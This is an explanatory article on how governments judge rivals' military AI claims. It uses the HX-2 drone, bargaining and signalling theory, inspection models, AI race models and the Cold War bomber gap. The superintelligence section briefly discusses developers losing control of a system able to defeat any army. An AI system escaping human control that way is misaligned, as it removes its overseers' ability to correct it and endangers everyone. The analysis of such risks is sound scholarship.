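# How governments monitor rivals' military AI and detect inflated or faked claims of capability

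## What governments need to know about military AI, and why it is hard to see

Governments watch one another's armed forces, and now their use of artificial intelligence (AI), to decide what to buy, what to defend against and how much risk to run in a crisis. The term AI covers software that performs tasks that once took human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed, planning a route or writing computer code. Most current systems use an AI model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that a developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Armed forces use these models to sort intelligence, suggest targets, guide drones and find weaknesses in computer networks.

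When a rival announces an AI weapon, an intelligence analyst has to work out what lies behind the announcement. It could be any of five things:

1. A plan: a strategy, a budget line or a design, with nothing yet built.
2. A laboratory result: software that does the task in simulation or on stored data.
3. A prototype: a few working examples that perform under conditions the developer or buyer has chosen.
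4. A fielded capability: a system that ordinary units have and can use.
5. A capability that works in war: a system that does its job often enough against an enemy who is trying to stop it.

How a government should respond to a rival's military AI depends on how far its development has progressed. If the rival only has a plan, the government has years to prepare, but if the weapon already works in war, it needs a countermeasure now. A government that mistakes a plan for a working weapon wastes money, and one that makes the opposite mistake may lose a battle.

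### One drone through the five stages

The HX-2 is a small electric attack drone from Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 to bring AI into European armed forces. It has a much longer public record than most Chinese or Russian weapons, so it shows what an analyst in Moscow, for example, would have to piece together.

In a press release on 2 December 2024, Helsing (2024) presented the HX-2, a drone with a range of up to 100 km, onboard AI to resist jamming, and the ability to fly in swarms under a single operator. The company said that the HX-2 was already in production and that its "core technology" was in use in Ukraine, which could mean software running on some other aircraft. Outsiders could not tell from the text whether the swarm function was planned, had worked in a laboratory, or had flown. On its product page, *HX-2*, Helsing went further and described the drone as "immune" to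 hostile electronic warfare, meaning jamming and similar interference.

The Kyiv Post, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, described a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025 that covered Helsing's drones for Ukraine. The drones were supposed to find targets in the camera picture, steer themselves on the way, and guide themselves through the final approach, but according to the presentation they lacked the AI components for all three. If so, the HX-2 had reached the front while its AI was still at an earlier stage of development. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

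Test results look better, but they are limited. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Helsing told the defence publisher Janes the HX-2 had finished three weeks of trials in Portugal with a "100% strike rate". The trials included moving targets and jammed satellite navigation. In November 2026 the German procurement office announced that the HX-2 and a competitor had passed live-fire tests. It did not disclose how many shots it had fired or how many had hit, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). Those tests covered the final approach and the warhead but not the search for a target, where AI matters most.

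Front-line crews in Ukraine fly the drone, but in Germany it was still a prototype. It had not completed qualification by late November 2026, and the army planned to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with it in 2027. Orders are a poor guide to how many drones are in use. Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 drones in an earlier Ukrainian order, for a simpler model, and about 40% of those delivered were still in storage, according to the ministry presentation.

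Evidence from combat is mixed. The presentation put the HX-2's take-off rate in front-line tests at 25%. According to *WELT*, the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's account of reporting in the newspaper Die Welt, the drone hit its target in five of 14 attempts. With so few attempts, the true hit rate could be anywhere between about 13% and 65% by the usual statistical standard. A Ukrainian commander told the German broadcaster DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare, which is hard to square with the description "immune". The commander also praised its speed and said that it could pick out targets by itself but could not tell whether a target was already destroyed, according to the DW text in ABP Live's *German-Made AI Drones Deployed On Ukraine Front Line, Troops Flag Technical Issues*.

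Helsing replied to DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a "fundamental assessment". By October 2026, an unnamed industry source was telling Janes that the drone had flown thousands of missions over the previous year, and that crews valued it near Donetsk because it does not depend on the Starlink satellite network. According to 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*, analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that independent sources could hardly confirm this. On this evidence, the HX-2 has reached the fourth stage in Ukraine. Whether it has reached the fifth is still uncertain, because the unfavourable figures are early and rest on small numbers, while the favourable ones come from people with a commercial interest.

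### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles or ships

Missiles need factories, launchers and bases, and intelligence agencies have decades of practice counting them. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress in 2026 that China's Rocket Force had about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range, 550 intermediate-range and 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. He gave no such figure for AI, and described Russian drones as having "limited AI-enabled capabilities" for navigation and target detection since 2023. Some of the detail may be secret, but AI also has no obvious unit to count.

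Military AI is hard to monitor partly because it is software. A developer can copy it at almost no cost and change it overnight. Helsing, for example, advertises over-the-air updates for its HX-2 drone. An accurate report on a drone's performance in March may be out of date by June, even if the same number of aircraft are in the same hangars.

A photograph also reveals little about how autonomous a drone is. The same airframe may be under a pilot's control from launch to impact, or may fly part or all of the way by itself, and it may look the same from the outside. The HX-2 is partly autonomous. The pilot confirms a target that the software has proposed, and the drone then completes the attack alone. Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, warns against overstating autonomy in Ukraine, where AI mostly helps pilots lock on to targets and get past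 jamming.

Much of the technology is also dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. Bego, a researcher at the London institute Chatham House, describes a range from commercial cloud services, on which armed forces also rely, to drone-targeting software, which an oil company might adapt to inspect remote installations. An analyst therefore learns little from the fact that an army has adopted a commercial model, since military uses of AI include many besides weapons. For example, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its military healthcare system, according to an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

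The performance of military AI also depends on the equipment and people around the model. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle was the gap between a prototype and a system that troops trust. To close it, an armed force needs clean data, secure places to run the software, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for the purpose. The HX-2's reported troubles fit this account. Die Welt's list of causes included unstable video transmission and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres, and DW found technicians struggling to connect the drone to its ground station. These problems are separate from a model's ability to recognise a tank, so two armies with identical software could get very different results, depending on their data, radios and crew training.

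A government therefore needs both a list of a rival's systems and a net assessment, which compares how the two sides' forces would perform against each other, weaknesses included. For Moscow, the HX-2's nominal range matters less than whether Russian jammers can stop it and whether Ukraine has anything else that can reach the same roads.

### The part private companies play

Commercial laboratories build the general-purpose models. Bego recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each signed agreements with the US Defense Department by 2025. In December of that year, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff secure access to commercial models. Newer defence firms such as Helsing and the American company Anduril build weapons around software. Ordinary technology companies supply much of the rest, and large American ones held Pentagon contracts worth an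 estimated $53 billion between 2018 and 2022. Adams told Congress that commercial enterprises and universities in China supply the PLA alongside the traditional arms manufacturers.

This arrangement leaves much of the knowledge outside government, even at home. The German state paid for Helsing's drones, and the company has close ties to the German armed forces, yet the German ministry received the figure of five hits in 14 in a Ukrainian document. Ownership can also be hidden, so a government may not know who is behind a chip designer in its own country. Adams reported that China has turned to indirect ways of investing in microelectronics firms, which hide its connection to them, because the United States and its allies screen its investments.

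Governments also need to know the commercial terms on which a rival's military uses AI. Anthropic was the first company to put leading models on classified US networks. It then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the company sued. A foreign analyst who had listed Anthropic's models as a fielded American capability would have needed to read the contract to see how easily the US could lose that capability.

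Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs AI models it has not published, so the true gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### How claims mislead, and who makes them

A capability claim is a statement or display by a state or company that it can do some military or technical task. The mildest kind of misleading claim exaggerates the performance, numbers or stage of development of something that exists. "Immune" is an example, if the commander who flies the drone is right. A parade can exaggerate too. In September 2025 Beijing showed what Adams described as both fielded and developmental weapons, and spectators could not tell which were which.

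Faked claims go further than inflated ones because they describe something that does not exist or an event that never took place. Examples would include staged videos and invented test results. State media are a natural channel for such claims. In June 2025, North Korean state media claimed that the country had simulated a nuclear counterstrike, which Adams reported as a claim. The exercise may well have happened, but a reader who had only the broadcast could not tell whether it was real.

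States conceal military strength by withholding information. China announced a military budget of $253 billion for 2025, but the DIA estimates actual spending at $325 billion to $400 billion because the official figure omits items such as subsidies to arms companies. States also conceal weaknesses. The Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to DW had found several faults in the HX-2 but would not make them public because Russians could read about them.

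People can misreport a rival's AI capabilities without meaning to deceive anyone. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2026, Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, mentioned an extortion operation in which "cyber actors" had used an AI tool, but she did not name a country. The news site Defense One reported that she had described a "China-run" operation. She may have added the attribution aloud. If she did not, Defense One mistakenly presented an unattributed crime as evidence of a Chinese capability.

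States and their media have the clearest motives to mislead, because they may deter an enemy by exaggerating a weapon or surprise him by hiding one. Contractors want orders, and researchers want grants and attention. Researchers can also describe a result on tidy data as though the system were ready for the field. The people who assess threats can have motives to mislead too, and their mistakes are harder for a government to catch because they are on its own side. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that American AI developers and some AI safety organisations invoke an arms race with China that the evidence does not support, and that this talk lowers the safety standards for military systems. They are right that a claim cannot be tested until someone specifies what the system is for. Their doubts about whether military AI works at all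 are weaker as a general rule, because a lack of proof that a system works does not show that it fails.

### Who does the watching

Intelligence agencies have the widest remit, because they can intercept communications, recruit informants and direct satellites. Defence ministries add what they learn from weapons tests and from allies at war. Government AI testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run their own tests on commercial models, including foreign ones. Research agencies like the Pentagon's DARPA employ or fund people who can judge whether a technical claim is plausible.

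Outside analysts rely on open-source intelligence, the analysis of material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as tenders, scientific papers, videos and commercial satellite images. For example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes in its *Letter from the Director* how it uses the PLA's contracting records to anticipate what China will do. Journalists also contribute evidence, and most of the public evidence against the HX-2 came from Bloomberg, Die Welt and DW.

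The best-known public product of this work is the Annual Threat Assessment of the US intelligence agencies. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that the edition of 18 March 2026 is the first with a dedicated section on technology. The assessment calls AI a defining technology of the century and China the "most capable competitor" to the United States, and says China aims to take the lead by 2030. Passages quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) credit China's progress in spreading AI to its talent, data, state funding and foreign partnerships. The assessment also says that AI has influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts.

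These statements are modest when measured against the five stages. An aim for 2030 is a plan, and use in recent conflicts implies that systems are in the field but does not show how well they worked. Gabbard was far more exact about missiles in the same testimony, saying that the agencies expect the number able to threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

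Critics fault the assessment for understating the danger. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) credits the assessment's broad analysis of cyber threats but objects that it hedges on specific operations under way. Kozlowskyj notes that it omits AI's role in disinformation and does not name Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure. Ignorance cannot explain the missing names, because Adams described both groups by name in his own statement to Congress. He added that more detail was available at higher classifications.

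## Theory: why states bluff, hide and misread each other

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by accepting a similar settlement without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do this, and found two good answers. One is that a government may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain. The other, which bears directly on military intelligence, is that governments know things about their own forces that their rivals do not, and have reasons to misrepresent what they know.

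### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

In one of Fearon's examples, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $100 − $20 = $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both sides that much. If both expect an even contest, each expects only $30 from war, so any split that leaves both with at least $30 is better than fighting. More generally, suppose the first state thinks it would win with probability p, and the second thinks it would win with probability r. By the same arithmetic, a peaceful bargain exists only if

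(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, which means p + r ≤ 1.4.

When the two sides agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning, p and r, add up to 1. Because war is costly, both sides can still gain from a bargain despite some false confidence, until p + r exceeds 1.4. A weapon that one side counts on and the other has never heard of could account for much of that excess.

The two sides could close the gap by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has an incentive to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it so that a rival cannot prepare. Rivals know this, so they discount what they hear. Suppose state A would demand less whenever state B announced a powerful new weapon. B would then make the announcement whether or not it had the weapon, and A would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call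 such a statement cheap talk, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest state can.

States can also disbelieve a rival's true statements. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Berlin misjudged Russia's will to fight. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of misjudged strength. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and the historian Ian Nish suggests that Japan's secrecy may have been one cause. The British, who were Japan's allies and knew its forces better, did not share the Russian view.

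Fearon considers it plausible that two teams of analysts with the same facts could reach different conclusions because war is complicated, but his strict theory leaves this out. Such disagreement is hard to leave out when AI is involved. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that governments are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, since current methods of measuring it are imprecise. They add that one side might enter a confrontation unaware that the other had already broken into its networks. A government may also know little about its own systems, as Germany did about the HX-2. Two governments could therefore share their information honestly and still both expect to win.

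### How much a display should change a government's mind

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a display is worth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a certain AI weapon. A state that has the weapon displays it 60% of the time, and a state without it fakes a display 30% of the time. The rival now puts on a display. The chance that it has the weapon is

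(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 33%.

Of 100 such rivals, 20 would have the weapon, and 12 of those would display it. The other 80 would lack it, but 24 of them would fake a display. Only 12 of the 36 displays would be real, so a rival that puts on a display is still twice as likely to be bluffing as to have the weapon.

Now suppose the government sees the rival pass a harder test, such as a trial in which foreign observers choose the targets on the day. States with the weapon still pass 60% of the time, but states without it pass only 5% of the time. Of the 100 rivals, 12 now pass with the weapon and four pass without it, so the government's belief that its rival has the weapon rises to 12/16, or 75%. This is higher than after the easier test only because a state without the weapon is much less likely to pass.

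A costly signal is an act that is hard or expensive for a bluffer to imitate. Fearon's condition is that a weaker or less determined state might not wish to send it. His examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties. A military parade can be expensive and still fail this condition, because a state with mock-ups can pay for one as easily as a state with working weapons. The signals that best prove a state's resolve are often the ones that create a real risk of war.

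In the same example, a government learns little from silence. If the rival displays nothing, the chance that it has the weapon falls only from 20% to 12.5%, because 40% of the states that have it keep it hidden. If owners showed the weapon only 10% of the time and bluffers faked it 5% of the time, silence would lower the estimate only to about 19%. Repeated displays can also mislead, because five videos that could all be faked with the same editing trick are little stronger evidence than one.

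### When states show a capability and when they hide it

A state's decision to reveal a weapon depends partly on whether the weapon will still work once the enemy knows about it, as a tank would. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines what it calls clandestine capabilities, which may stop working altogether once revealed. For example, an enemy that learns of an attack through a flaw in its software can repair the flaw. A state cannot use such a weapon to deter anyone while keeping it secret. The enemy may not believe a claim without proof, but proof may let the enemy fix the weakness.

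In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that whether a state reveals a capability in peacetime depends on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond. A state can risk revealing a capability that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter, but it will conceal one that is unique and easy to counter. The choice is less clear for the other two combinations.

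The United States first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines and later advertised it. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long explained that in the 1960s the tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials also thought the Soviet Union could counter the tracking fairly easily, so they kept it secret. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy then betrayed the secret. The Soviet navy developed longer-range missiles and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find them and believed that Soviet shipyards would have great trouble building quieter boats. Its admirals now discussed the tracking openly in Congress to persuade Moscow that it could not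 win that competition.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that states need not choose between revealing a capability and hiding it. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance and keep the missile's design secret. The United States seems to have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked but fed it false details about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system, though the account of the deception comes largely from a man who says he helped design it. Holmes also points out that secrecy can keep crews from ever practising with a weapon in realistic conditions, so they may use it badly in war.

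States sometimes reveal a capability to make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* considers disclosures that lead competitors to spend on defences against something they only partly understand. Exaggerating a weapon's capability could have the same effect.

All this biases what outsiders see of military AI. A state can safely show a large fleet of cheap drones, because an enemy who has seen them still has to shoot them down. It has good reason to hide a method of fooling the enemy's image-recognition software, because the enemy might fix the software by retraining it. Public displays will therefore include too few weapons that depend on surprise, and too many bluffs and weapons that work without it.

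### What follows from overestimating or underestimating a rival

The damage from a wrong estimate depends on what the rival wants. Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the deterrence model, a state that wants to take something attacks when it believes its opponents are weak or will not fight. Hitler's Germany is the usual example. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's defensive measures as preparation for an attack and arms in reply. Many writers have read the years before 1914 this way. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls the first kind of rival greedy and the second insecure.

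| | The government overestimates the rival | The government underestimates the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence model** (greedy rival) | It wastes money but keeps the peace, unless fear drives it to make concessions | It is too weak to deter, and the rival may attack |
| **Spiral model** (insecure rival) | Its extra weapons frighten the rival, which arms in reply | Both sides arm less, though the government may push the rival too hard |

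An intelligence service that leans towards the worst case is therefore taking a precaution under the deterrence model but doing harm under the spiral model. The rival's reaction can also hide the original mistake. If the United States wrongly credited China with autonomous submarines and built its own in response, China might then build some, and the first estimate would look correct.

Bluffing also has different effects in the two models. A weak state that faces a greedy neighbour may gain time by pretending to be strong. If the neighbour is only frightened, the same pretence gives it a reason to arm, and the bluffer ends up facing a better-armed neighbour without the strength it claimed to have.

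Fearon doubts that the spiral model explains war by itself. He asks why two states that do not want to fight cannot signal this to each other and come to terms. Part of the answer lies in the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If a state can buy weapons that are plainly useful only for defence, it can signal peaceful aims by buying them. Military AI rarely offers that option. Software that recognises aircraft can guide an air-defence battery or a strike on an airfield, and a foreign observer may be unable to tell which it is used for.

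Real governments can also be greedy and insecure at once, and then neither column of the table offers a safe mistake.

### Inspection that reassures one side and exposes the other

Inspection could let states check a rival's claims without relying on its word, but they seldom use it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine the reasons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could settle that fear by letting inspectors in, so something must stop it from doing so.

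Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, a deal deters secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater forfeits if the watcher finds out about the secret programme. The watcher finds out if the programme succeeds, with probability λ, or if it has not yet succeeded but the watcher detects it, with probability τ. The right side is the cheater's expected gain, which is the advantage G from the new weapon multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost k of the programme. The factor δ discounts payoffs that arrive in the next period. The faster a state could build the weapon in secret, and the more the weapon would change the balance, the better the monitoring has to be.

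Better monitoring also reveals information unrelated to the deal. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may learn where its fuel is, how its guards work or how poor its radios are. At some point the inspecting state knows so much that it would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has to be thorough enough to catch a cheater and limited enough to keep the inspected side safe. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides cannot make a deal.

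Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq's record of concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, and they concluded that the programmes continued. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

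AI is very different from the warships. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to control than ships because they are small and look like civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines a further difficulty with dual-use technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when they cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and their inspections expose more secrets when the technology is used throughout an economy and an army. Some inspection schemes for AI chips try to limit this exposure by checking how much computing a site does while keeping the content of that computing private.

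The model is also too optimistic when applied to AI, because it assumes that the watching state never gets a false alarm and knows at once when the other side has succeeded in arming. But a large commercial training run can look like a military one from outside, and a government could adopt a new AI model without anyone abroad noticing.

### Races for a new technology

Besides the risk of war, a race to develop a new technology carries the danger that competitors will neglect safety to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

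In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

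How careful the teams are depends on what they know. The winner's safety level, which can never exceed 1, is:

- s = μ/(ne) if no team knows any capability, even its own
- s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)) if each team knows only its own capability
- s = Δ/e if every team knows every capability, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team

The last formula follows from the second team's choice. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. It stays behind only if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above Δ/e without being overtaken.

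For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The model's best-known result is that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three, but this has little practical use because governments usually know something about their own programmes. Spying on a rival moves a government from the fourth column towards the fifth, which can lower or raise the risk. Learning the rival's position lowers the risk from 56% to 42% with moderate enmity (the second row), but raises it from 33% to 42% with total enmity and a wide range of skill (the third row).

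Better intelligence makes some races safer and others more dangerous, because a leading state that learns it is far ahead can be careful, while one that learns its rival is close behind has to cut corners on safety. The average effect depends on how often each case occurs. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later built a model around this problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

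*Racing to the Precipice* does not model bluffing, but its last formula suggests what a successful bluff would do. Suppose enmity is total and the leading team is 0.6 ahead in capability. The leader sets safety at 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the second team convinces the leader that the gap is only 0.3, the leader lowers safety to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The bluff makes the second team's own destruction more likely without improving its chance of winning.

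The model is very simple. The winner takes everything, and the teams cannot negotiate, sabotage one another or drop out, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts. But it is still a counterexample to the common assumption that transparency always calms rivals. Coe and Vaynman give a second, in which inspectors find weaknesses worth attacking. Rendall and colleagues give a third. They think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very fast.

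Transparency calms a rival when the truth is less frightening than the rival's guess, as it was in the American "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, and when the rival cannot use what it learns to attack. A government considering opening its programme to a rival needs to consider what the rival believes now, because openness could alarm a rival that underestimates the programme.

### Weapons that a state did not need

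Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judges a state's build-up against a rival by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself. If the state's situation required more weapons, arming was the right policy even if it led to war. Glaser calls a build-up that poorly fits the situation suboptimal arming, which leaves the state less secure than restraint would have and unnecessarily makes war more likely.

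Faked AI could lead states to make many poor arms investments. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to match something nobody can build.

The main difficulty with Glaser's concept is that a government has to decide before it knows the truth. In the earlier example, the rival's display raised the government's belief that the weapon was real from 20% to 33%. If a countermeasure costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion of damage from a real weapon, it is worth buying whenever the chance that the weapon is real exceeds 25%. The government should therefore buy it after the display but not before, even though two out of three such purchases will turn out to be unnecessary. The decision would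 still be sound if the rival later turned out to have been bluffing and the money looked wasted.

The atomic bomb raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Many scientists supported the American bomb project because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin article calls this a mistaken sprint but also argues that the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew that year. The absence of the feared weapon is therefore not enough to show that a government armed suboptimally. The charge is strongest where the government ignored evidence it had or could easily have got better evidence.

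### Superintelligence and the trust dilemma

Researchers have also applied these ideas to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Some Americans have called for a new Manhattan Project to build it before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what supporters of such a race assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea.

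If China believed that an American project would soon put it at America's mercy, it would have reason to attack the project before completion. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its size would make it hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Even after one side won, its developers could lose control of a system able to defeat any army, which would be catastrophic. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

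Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by matching what it expects its rival to do (10 against 2 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races). If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, even mediocre monitoring would be enough to keep both sides from racing.

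The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning the race alone, which assumes that winning would be nearly as bad as losing. People who want to race do not believe that. If the payoff is 9, a state needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the payoff is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how easily a government could convince itself to race. The United States would go ahead if it saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not.

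Katzke and Futerman's confidence in monitoring may not stay justified either. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, but they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make it harder to spot. Rendall and colleagues think algorithms will eventually improve enough for developers to use widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman's argument also covers only a technology that would decide the whole contest at once. It offers much less guidance on drones, targeting software and hacking tools, where a lead is usually partial and temporary, and they doubt that arms control could work for AI in general.

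Whether the two countries are in such a race is a matter of perception. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They warn that China might start racing if Americans keep insisting that the race is on. This would fit the spiral model, in which a state that wrongly treats another as a rival turns it into one.

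## Historical cases of misjudged capability

Governments have often armed against weapons their rivals did not have, and have also overlooked real ones. For the older cases, archives now show both what a government believed and what was true, so historians can measure the error and see what corrected it.

### The bomber gap

At Moscow's Aviation Day on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in groups of ten, nine and nine. The Bison was a new Soviet jet bomber that looked able to reach the United States. According to an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, US Air Force analysts assumed that only about half the fleet had flown, doubled the count, and raised their forecasts of Soviet production.

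The usual explanation is that the Soviets flew the same few aircraft past more than once, but accounts differ. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says ten aircraft were mistaken for at least 20. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), Michael Krepon writes that ten aircraft flew past six times and looked like 60. Kaplan notes that nobody has ever confirmed the repeated flypast, so one of the best-known fake displays of the Cold War may be partly legend.

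The forecast depended more on analysts' assumptions about the factory. They worked out its floor space from German wartime aerial photographs, assumed that it ran two shifts, and applied a "learning curve", the American aircraft industry's rule for how output grows with practice. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would open a second factory. They had calculated that it would need about 500 bombers to hit its targets in America, and they trusted evidence that fitted this number. The official US estimate of March 1956, since published by the CIA, credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons and 35 propeller-driven Bear heavy bombers. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, but warned that this forecast could not be made with confidence.

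Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, held three months of hearings on air power in 1956. General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on. That June, Senate Democrats prepared to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget, an effort Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called "phony", according to the press report *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. The administration also sped up production of the B-52 bomber before the error came to light, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

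The first good evidence came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach. In July 1956 it photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The pictures showed no Bison bombers, though the US Air Force had claimed almost 100 existed. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits these photographs with settling the matter and letting the White House refuse requests for more B-52s.

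Forecasts fell much more slowly. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House by the president's son, compares two of them. In November 1957, well over a year after the photographs, the forecast for 1960 was still 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers. The December 1958 forecast was 100 to 200. Analysts could tell from photographs of an empty airfield how few bombers existed in 1956, but not how many the factory would build by 1960.

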